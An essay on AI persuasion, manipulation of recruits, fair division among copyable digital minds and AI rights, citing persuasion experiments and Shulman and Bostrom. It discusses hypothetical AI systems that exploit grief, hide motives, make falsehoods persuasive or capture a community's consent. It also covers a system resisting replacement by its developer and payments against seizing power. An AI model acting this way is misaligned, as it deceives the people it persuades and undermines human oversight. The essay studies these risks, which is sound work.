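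Imagine that Miriam, who is 24, lost her brother a week ago. A religious commune's AI contacts her. It tells her truthfully that the commune's members are less lonely than people elsewhere, and shows her the survey behind this claim. It plays her a recording of the choir singing her grandmother's favourite hymn, and she cries. It doesn't mention that it chose this week because grieving people are more likely to join, or that the commune will receive her share of resources. She joins the next day.

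If manipulation means bypassing reason, the survey is acceptable and the hymn is suspect, because it moves Miriam without giving her a reason. This seems too strict, since the singing is a fair sample of life in the commune and few people choose a home by argument alone. If manipulation means hidden exploitation, the hymn is harmless in itself, and the AI did wrong by choosing that week and concealing what the commune would gain. This definition seems closer to what is troubling about the conversation, but under it, an AI that told Miriam exactly what it was doing and still persuaded her would not have manipulated her.

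A guardian would probably find hidden exploitation easier to police, because it can check for concealed payments without deciding whether tears are a good reason to join. It would still have to decide what counts as a weakness, and the commune might say that grief had shown Miriam what matters.

### How persuasive is AI now?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The best experts could win £1,000. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions,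 who helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours each preparing.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote nearly 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Without those limits, it still had an advantage after the debaters it had beaten practised against it.

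The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already studied what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Choosing each reply with a second model, trained to predict which replies would change people's minds, raised the effect of one small open-source model from about 6 points to 9. The small model was then at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger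 commercial model, so even a community with little money could afford a persuasive recruiter.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent. The false claims seem to be a by-product of these methods, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

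These results make it harder to define manipulation as bypassing reason. The AI seems to have persuaded people largely by giving them reasons, though it gave those reasons faster than anyone could check them.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI becomes much more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to the listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as a human. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Neither experiment gave the AI years of someone's private messages, which a community's own AI might have.

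The same ability can weaken people's false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Those who discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo believed it about 20 per cent less afterwards, and the effect had not faded two months later. A complete ban on persuasive AI would therefore also deprive people of help in questioning falsehoods their community taught them.

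None of these experiments tested anything close to a lifelong commitment. A 13-point shift in someone's view of a policy isn't usually enough to make them leave home. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were volunteers who talked by text with strangers, so the results may not extend to friends, elders or face-to-face meetings.

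However, a community's AI could talk to someone every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If a conversation every two weeks permanently moved someone's view by 1.9 points, and the changes added up, the view would move by almost 50 points in a year, though they probably wouldn't add up so neatly. AI that can talk almost anyone into almost any way of life is still a conjecture, but a framework meant to last for centuries has to allow for it.

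### Recruiters, closed communities and the guardian

A recruiter has to persuade people who can still hear from others. Miriam's friends may talk her out of joining, and other communities may try to recruit her too. Competing recruiters can expose each other's lies, but they also have a reason to exaggerate if every new member brings a share of resources.

A community that wants to keep its members can control what they hear. Today this takes constant work. Parents have to vet books, websites and friends, and the approved substitutes are often dull. AI could supply the traditionalists with endless gripping novels in which faith wins, tutor their children in every subject the elders approve of, and notice the first signs of doubt in a teenager's messages. Parents would also have better reasons to shelter their children if the outside world were full of recruiters like the one that found Miriam.

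The elders' AI may not be able to tell an honest outsider from a skilled swindler, and the elders have a reason to keep out both. An honest AI may therefore never reach everyone, even though a curious teenager could start talking to it in a single evening.

The guardian can steer people without trying to. Someone has to tell them which communities exist, and the order and wording can influence their choice. In the earlier example, a fifth of each generation left the valley, and about a third of its population remained after five generations. If the guardian described the outside world more warmly and a quarter left each time, only 24 per cent would remain. Staying silent would also steer people, because they would then hear only from their own community. The guardian also has no rival to offset some of its influence, as competing recruiters may do for one another.

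### A cruel community with loyal members

Readers of Audrey Tang's talk *Plurality and 6pack.care* debated what happens when a community's own AI has this kind of influence. One worried that an AI with fixed values would treat a community as a gardener treats a garden, cutting off whatever grew against its preferences. Tang answered that each community could write its own rules in plain language, and that its AI would adapt when the community's values changed. A further comment described a hypothetical community devoted to maximising suffering, with assembly lines for slaughter and execution. Its AI was so persuasive that every human there stayed committed to these values, so nobody asked to change the rules.

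If the victims include animals or people who refuse, the guardian could intervene no matter how loyal the members are. The right response is less clear if the members are the only victims and all say they want this life.

Consent is normally evidence of how people are treated. Suppose that 95 per cent of people in good communities say they are content, but only 10 per cent in terrible ones do. If someone says she is content, that is fairly good evidence that her community is good. If AI raises the figure in terrible communities to 95 per cent, her answer no longer helps the guardian tell the two kinds apart. An AI that guaranteed contentment would also harm the traditionalists, because even if life in the valley was good, its members saying so would no longer be evidence of it. The elders therefore have a reason to let some outside voices in.

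Consent also gives people authority over their own lives, so others must respect even choices they think foolish. The cruel community's members seem to lack this authority, because their AI has in effect chosen for them. Everyone gets many of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and if inherited values didn't count, nobody could consent to anything. But in the cruel community, one system controls what people hear and can answer each doubt before it grows, so its members' consent should carry very little weight.

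It doesn't follow that outsiders may do whatever they like. Two questions in the comment are whether other AI systems could destroy the cruel one, persuade its members across a closed network, or cut off its materials and sunlight, and whether the cruel AI could do the same to everybody else. By persuading the members to give up cruelty, the guardian would replace the cruel AI's influence with its own. It seems better to stop the executions, which nobody can reverse, then switch off the cruel AI and wait to see what people want.

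The guardian could justify this with a rule about methods rather than values, such as a ban on any AI that stops people from hearing outsiders. Under such a rule, the cruel community could not claim the right to attack open communities, but the filters in the traditionalists' valley would also be banned.

Tang's design relies on people belonging to many overlapping communities, so that no single AI dominates a whole person. It also relies on rights to contest decisions, inspect the systems and leave. These conditions would make it much harder for a cruel community to capture its members, but they would be a poor fit for the traditionalists, who want their children to belong to one community.

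### Ways to protect choice

The simplest protection for Miriam would be a wait of several months before any binding commitment. If the effects of persuasion fade as they did in the experiments, much of the effect of one conversation would wear off in that time. Like a cap on early deals, a wait wouldn't require anyone to judge who is wise. But the commune's AI would have to leave her alone in the meantime, or it could renew the effect every week. The wait should apply only to joining and to permanent vows, because someone who wants to leave may be in danger.

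A trial stay would teach Miriam things that no conversation could, such as whether she can bear the early prayers. The stay is a less reliable guide to life in the commune if visitors are treated better than members. After three months she would also have friends there, which would make it harder to go home.

A personal AI adviser could help her use the time well. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes several such tools, including one that would brief her on her options and on the interests of everyone involved. Another would coach her by asking probing questions and letting her do most of the talking. A "guardian angel" (separate from the guardian AI) would watch for signs that she was tired, hurried or upset and warn her before she did something she might regret. It might have suggested that Miriam wait a month.

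Forethought acknowledges that people will use such tools only if they have a lot of trust in them, that warnings can seem paternalistic, and that the people who would gain most from reflection may be the least willing to try it. It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Whoever trains Miriam's adviser could have more influence over her than any recruiter.

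*Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes an AI that emulates a single user's personality, values and preferences. Such an AI might protect Miriam from a stranger with other aims. But if a woman in the valley believes that leaving would damn her, her AI adviser would share that belief.

Another possibility is to give everyone equal access to opposing advisers, as in a court case. Limiting how much and how fast each adviser could write would give Miriam time to check their claims. But even if the advisers are equally skilled, listeners may not reach the truth, particularly if they can't recognise false claims. Someone would also have to choose which sides she heard, and a debate between the commune and the settlers might leave out the community that would suit her best.

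Requiring disclosure would have fewer drawbacks. A recruiting AI could have to reveal that it is an AI, whom it works for and what the community would gain if the person joined. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* suggests tools that trace where a claim came from, and tests that let people compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. With disclosure, Miriam would know the commune's motive but might be just as likely to join.

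People who already live in a community need repeated chances to reconsider. Suppose a member has a one-in-ten chance of seriously considering alternatives at each yearly private interview. Over 20 years, she has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once. But if the community's AI prepares her for every interview, the chance may be close to zero each time, in which case more interviews won't help. Repeated questions also burden people who value commitment. A monk's vow would mean something different if an official asked him every year whether he wanted to be released from it.

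Governments can also restrict the persuaders. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Grief might not count as such a vulnerability. In Miriam's case, a court would have to decide whether joining a strict commune was a significant harm. Such laws would also be hard to enforce against small models that any community could train to persuade.

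Most of these remedies give the guardian more influence, because it might run the advisers, conduct the interviews and enforce the limits. It could reduce that influence by publishing its scripts and listing communities in random order. Each community could write its own description, and others could reply. Random order would prevent a consistent bias towards one community, though some people would still choose whichever came first.

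### Who decides what a sound choice is?

To judge whether an influence is excessive, the guardian needs a standard for what a sound choice would have been without it. The AI Act refers to an informed decision, and Forethought wants people to make decisions they would endorse. The settlers might accept Miriam's choice if she had compared several communities and still approved of it a year later. The traditionalists may believe that people choose well only in prayer, with guidance from their elders and away from temptation. If so, they would regard an adviser that urged her to compare communities as the undue influence.

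The guardian could let people vote on the standard, but an AI might have influenced their votes. The guardian would then need another standard to decide whether the vote was sound, and people could dispute that one too. More intelligence doesn't end this regress. A superintelligence might predict exactly what Miriam would choose while grieving, after a year of prayer or after a year of travel, but its predictions wouldn't establish which choice should count.

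People could stop the regress at a few rules that most communities accept for their own reasons. They might ban lies about facts that anyone can check, concealed payments, and binding commitments soon after a bereavement. These rules would have protected Miriam, but they would do little for a child who has heard only carefully selected true statements.

The guardian could also hold a community to standards it already accepts. If the elders believe that forced faith is worthless, they should worry about an AI that makes doubt impossible, because they could no longer tell whether their children's faith was sincere. This concern might persuade them to remove some of the filters themselves. A community that places no value on free choice would have no such reason, and the guardian could protect its members' choices only by imposing a standard the community rejects.

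## Who counts in a fair division when minds can be copied

Equal shares, equal votes and fair bargains all require a list of who may take part, and copying minds changes how many people could be on it. Among humans, the list grows slowly because pregnancy takes nine months and raising a child takes years of costly care. A digital mind, one that runs as software, could copy itself as soon as someone supplied the hardware, and each copy would be an adult from the start.

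Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying could shrink a universal basic income until humans can't live on it. Suppose a fund pays $40,000 a year to each of 8 billion people. A million digital minds then become eligible, and their number doubles every month. After 13 months they outnumber humans, and the payment has fallen to about $20,000. After 23 months it is $38, which might keep a digital mind running but would leave a human to starve. The fund could instead spend its money wherever it buys the most life, but that would mean supporting a digital mind for a year rather than a human for a day.

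### When one bargainer becomes nine

Bargaining has the same weakness. The maximisers who want happy minds and the shrine-builders both have linear values, so with fallbacks of zero the Nash solution gives each side half. If each side starts as a single mind, and the happy-minds maximiser then makes eight copies of itself and all nine bargain separately, there are ten parties, and the product of their gains is largest when each gets a tenth. Since the nine want the same thing, 90 per cent of the stock now goes to making happy minds, although the shrine-builder's values and fallback haven't changed. In general, n identical minds facing one opponent get n/(n + 1) of the stock.

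Voting is even easier to exploit than bargaining. Nine copies can outvote one shrine-builder and take everything. With 1,000 people on each side, one extra copy would raise its side's bargaining share only from 50 to about 50.02 per cent, but under majority rule it would decide the vote.

If both sides copy, they may waste a great deal and end up where they started. Suppose each copy costs a millionth of what the stock is worth, and each side pays from separate savings. It is worth adding copies until one more would raise a side's share by less than a millionth, which happens when each side has 250,000. They then split the stock equally, as they would have done with no copies at all, but together they have spent the equivalent of half of it. (The happy-minds side may not regret this if its copies are happy.)

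In 1977 Harsanyi described the reverse effect, in which parties that merge into a single bargainer can get less than they would have got separately. This *joint-bargaining paradox* arises where everyone must agree before anyone gains. Three parties with linear values get a third each, but if two of them merge, they get half between them instead of two thirds. Imai works out another case in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*. Two parties have utility equal to the square root of their money, and a third has linear utility. Separately, the first two get a quarter each. If one of them represents both, they get a third between them instead of half. A mind that splits into nine exploits the paradox in reverse.

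Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports an explanation of the paradox by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues. A merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one, which helps outsiders. Vidal-Puga makes a coalition's chance of proposing the final deal proportional to its size, and the paradox disappears in the example he studies. This change is sensible when the members existed before the bargaining began, but if someone created them in order to bargain, it preserves the advantage gained by creating them, which a fair rule should remove.

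Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of rules in which a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of zero or more. In the example, the nine copies get 50 per cent of the stock if α is 0, 75 per cent if it is ½, and 90 per cent if it is 1. Only α = 0 removes the reward for copying altogether, but it also gives a hermit as much as a village of 500 people.

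### Five rules for new claimants

The table applies five possible rules to the shrine-builder and the nine copies, including the original. It assumes both sides began with equal property. In the last row, each of the nine gets ten times as much welfare as the shrine-builder from the same resources.

| Rule | Share of the nine together | What one new copy can claim |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard: one share per mind | 90% | 10% |
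| Head count frozen before the copying | 50% | Nothing |
| One share per lineage | 50% | One eighteenth, or 5.6% |
| Duty to endow every new mind | 50% | The minimum endowment |
| Shares by property | 50% | Nothing, unless the original gives it something |
| Shares weighted by capacity for welfare | 99% | 11% |

A *frozen head count* gives shares only to those who exist on a certain date. This rewards anyone who copies themselves before then. If a government announced in March that it would count everybody in June, the maximiser would make its copies in April and take 90 per cent. To prevent this, the date would have to pass before anyone heard of it. The rule also wrongs everyone who arrives later, including ordinary children. A girl born in the traditionalists' valley a day after the count would have no claim on the galaxies except what her parents left her.

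A *lineage* is an original mind together with all the copies that descend from it. If every lineage gets an equal share, copying doesn't increase a lineage's resources. But in a lineage of nine, a copy that never asked to exist gets a ninth of what the shrine-builder gets, even if their needs are the same. The rule also rewards passing copies off as originals, for instance by altering one until it can register as a new mind. If lineages bargain over their shares, the lineage of nine might gain by requiring eight members to approve any deal. *Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, presents a model in which a group's total doesn't depend on its size but rises with the majority it needs to ratify a deal. The model also predicts more inequality inside larger groups, so the nine members might not each get an eighteenth of the resources.

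A *duty to endow* requires whoever creates a mind to provide for it. In the example, if every new mind must receive at least 1 per cent of the stock, the maximiser's half can support no more than 50 minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such restrictions by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably ration births or make parents post a bond large enough to support each child. The duty is unfair to people who want children but are too poor to endow them, and it gives creators an incentive to make minds in secret or design them to need very little.

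Allocating *shares by property* also removes the gain from copying, since copies start with nothing. But this rule wrongs every mind that starts with nothing, especially one that is itself somebody's property. It also rewards people for seizing what they can before the division and for creating minds whose earnings they can keep.

Votes and resources probably need different rules. Creators can give a new mind some of their own wealth without taking anything from anyone else, but every additional vote dilutes all the others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates himself might have to share his voting power with the duplicates. This amounts to one vote per lineage, and the creator gives up voting power just as he gives up wealth to endow a new mind.

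The traditionalists' children would still get full votes, and a digital couple who raised two children might ask why theirs didn't. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept different rules on reproduction for digital and biological minds because copying is so much easier. It would be fairer to apply the restriction to any community that grows faster than a certain rate, whether its members are digital or biological. The guardian would then have to know what was running on every large computer. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memory of everything else.

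### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources, including fast copying. They call such a mind a *super-beneficiary*, a more polite term for Nozick's "utility monster". A utility monster gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them to give it everything.

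Digital minds might need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Their pleasures could be stronger too. Natural selection would have favored making human pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could design a digital mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human agony.

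If shares follow capacity for welfare, the human share shrinks whenever someone designs digital minds with a greater capacity. The rule rewards building super-beneficiaries, or minds that only appear to be super-beneficiaries, and it wrongs people whose needs are expensive, such as those with serious disabilities. People who reject utilitarianism also face this problem, because most of them think that greater need gives someone a stronger claim to public help.

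*Questions about and Objections to*, an Effective Altruism Forum post commenting on a paper by Shulman and Bostrom, argues that the paper conflates two cases. One mind's claim might outweigh a person's, or a great many minds might have ordinary claims that add up. The two cases need different rules. Dividing shares by lineage stops a crowd of copies from taking over but doesn't limit a single enormous claim. Under Nash bargaining, a mind that enjoys each galaxy a thousand times as much gets no more, because the units of utility don't affect the result, but a thousand copies would get more. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of giving every agent an equal say regardless of how strongly it feels, because something as simple as a thermostat might then count as much as a person.

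Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian should consider this 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as owning everything themselves, because digital minds would create such vast wealth. The settlers and the maximisers make the same kind of trade.

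Bostrom and Shulman add three minimum shares for humans, each proposed with less confidence than the one before. Everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, each person should get at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, and present humanity as a whole should control perhaps 10 per cent. In a universe of 10²² stars, a quadrillionth is ten million stars, yet the shares of 8 billion people add up to only 0.0008 per cent of the total. Each person can therefore receive a great deal while most resources remain free for other uses, as long as no recipients are added. If the 8 billion could double their number 17 times, their shares would use up all the resources.

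The compromise is harder to justify once the super-beneficiaries exist, because the humans' 0.01 per cent would do more good if it went to any of them instead. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This looks like manufacturing consent, but they reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed desires that conflict with those preferences.

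That reply would also excuse a great deal of exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant worker could copy itself into an enormous underclass whose members all agreed to their treatment. They therefore want creators to avoid making minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. That condition makes the proposal more acceptable, but people who create voters in bulk will still have chosen how those voters vote.

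### Is a copy a new claimant or the same one?

A copy seems to deserve a full share if it is a new person, but to have no claim to a second share if it is the same person as the original. Shulman and Bostrom leave open which it is when the copy is exact.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a different body. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character. If only one transplant had worked, Parfit would have said that he survived it. When both work, he can't be identical to both people, because they are different from each other, and neither is a better candidate. Yet it would be strange to say that he died because the second operation also succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory,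 intention and character, rather than identity. One person can have this continuity with two later people.

This suggests that we can divide resources fairly without settling whether a copy is "the same person", by looking at where each claim comes from. If the original earned a house, the two copies must share a single claim to it, just as they must share the original's debts. But if both copies are cold, each needs warmth, because warming one does nothing for the other. Bostrom and Shulman likewise hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, while closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities. So claims based on the past should stay with the lineage, while each copy should have its own claims based on need. A duty to endow new minds fits this approach, since it meets each copy's needs from the lineage's own share.

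What the copies want also matters. If all nine want the universe to contain as many happy minds as possible, none has reason to care which of them holds the resources, and none loses anything as an individual when the lineage gets one share. But if each wants a long life of its own, a copy that receives an eighteenth has a grievance against the original that made it.

Psychological connections between copies also weaken with time, so after a century of separate experience two copies might be no more alike than siblings, and it would seem harsh to keep treating them as one lineage. But if a copy got a full share after a century of separate experience, one that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could qualify in about five weeks. The guardian could count calendar years instead, though this would be unfair to fast minds that had already diverged.

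### Which AI systems have moral claims?

Deciding how to count copies requires first deciding whether the original counts. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This would protect an exact digital emulation of a human brain. It gives much less guidance about a language model, because nobody knows what such a model experiences, if anything.

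They find it easier to attribute preferences than pleasure or pain to current AI, since some systems clearly pursue goals. They also say that existing training methods could probably produce a simulated animal that passed the usual behavioural tests for pain. If its damage sensors fed into a negative reward, it would learn to protect an injured limb and seek out a virtual painkiller. This could be taken as evidence that the program suffers or that the tests are too easy to pass.

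If, as a precaution, each system with a 10 per cent chance of moral status received a tenth of a share, 10,000 copies of one such system would receive 1,000 full shares. Either all the copies would have moral status or none would, so there is a 90 per cent chance that all those shares would go to things that can't benefit.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, on LessWrong, objects that Bostrom and Shulman try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the Declaration's basic categories won't survive. Copying does make categories such as "person" and "birth" harder to apply. But claims based on need don't depend on those categories, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering even if nobody can say how many persons it is.

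According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Bostrom and Shulman recommend that AI companies appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. They also want companies to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, perhaps at about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running them. Storage would let people postpone the question of moral status, provided that the settlement reserved something for systems that turned out to have a claim.

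### Rights for the sake of human safety

Another argument for including AI systems applies whether or not they feel anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans should protect themselves by giving advanced AI systems some legal rights. Today an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and a capable system with its own goals has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other first.

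They consider two obvious remedies inadequate. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little deterrence, because a misaligned system already expects humans to shut it down. As AI becomes more capable, humans can't credibly promise to honour a right not to be shut down. Such a right is also roughly zero-sum, since it helps the AI only at human expense.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans could then trade computing power for a cancer cure, and billions of smaller exchanges could follow. Each side would have more to lose by destroying its trading partner. A contract in which humans and AI only promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side destroyed in a breach could not sue.

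This works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may last longer than many people expect, even if AI becomes better at every task, because AI systems could still gain by leaving humans the work where they are least far behind. But that work might not pay enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from copies could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind. Trade with humans might also be worth less to an AI than the land and energy humans use. Humans would therefore need secure property before trading began, and Salib and Goldstein don't regard private-law rights as a complete solution.

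These rights are weaker than a right to a share in the original division. A corporation can own a mine, but it isn't entitled to a basic income or a vote. An AI system with the same rights could keep what it earned, but its copies would not be entitled to public money just because they exist.

Strategy and moral status often support different payments. MacAskill discusses paying a misaligned AI so that it doesn't gamble on seizing power, and such a payment should go to whichever system could do the most damage. Bostrom and Shulman think that misaligned systems may be *owed* compensation for the restrictions humans place on them for public safety. They add that humans could pay it after the danger had passed, when there would be no strategic reason to pay. The recipients can differ too, because a system that suffers may be helpless and a powerful one may feel nothing. Paying for restraint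 also gives AI systems, or the people who build them, a reason to look dangerous.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

In the United States, by contrast, at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature passed another in April. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

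SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The comparison fits a spelling checker, but it assumes an answer to whether systems that pursue their own goals should have rights. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient". Two critics in News From The States object that the bill rules on a metaphysical question. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and argues that they close the question permanently. A later legislature could repeal them, but AI systems would have no vote or legal standing with which to seek repeal.

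The case for these laws is stronger on voting. As long as anyone can produce a million identical voters, a legislature has good reason to keep them off the electoral roll, whether or not they can feel. But declaring that AI can't feel doesn't change whether a system can suffer. Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, which would rule out the trade that Salib and Goldstein recommend, even with systems that everyone agrees feel nothing.
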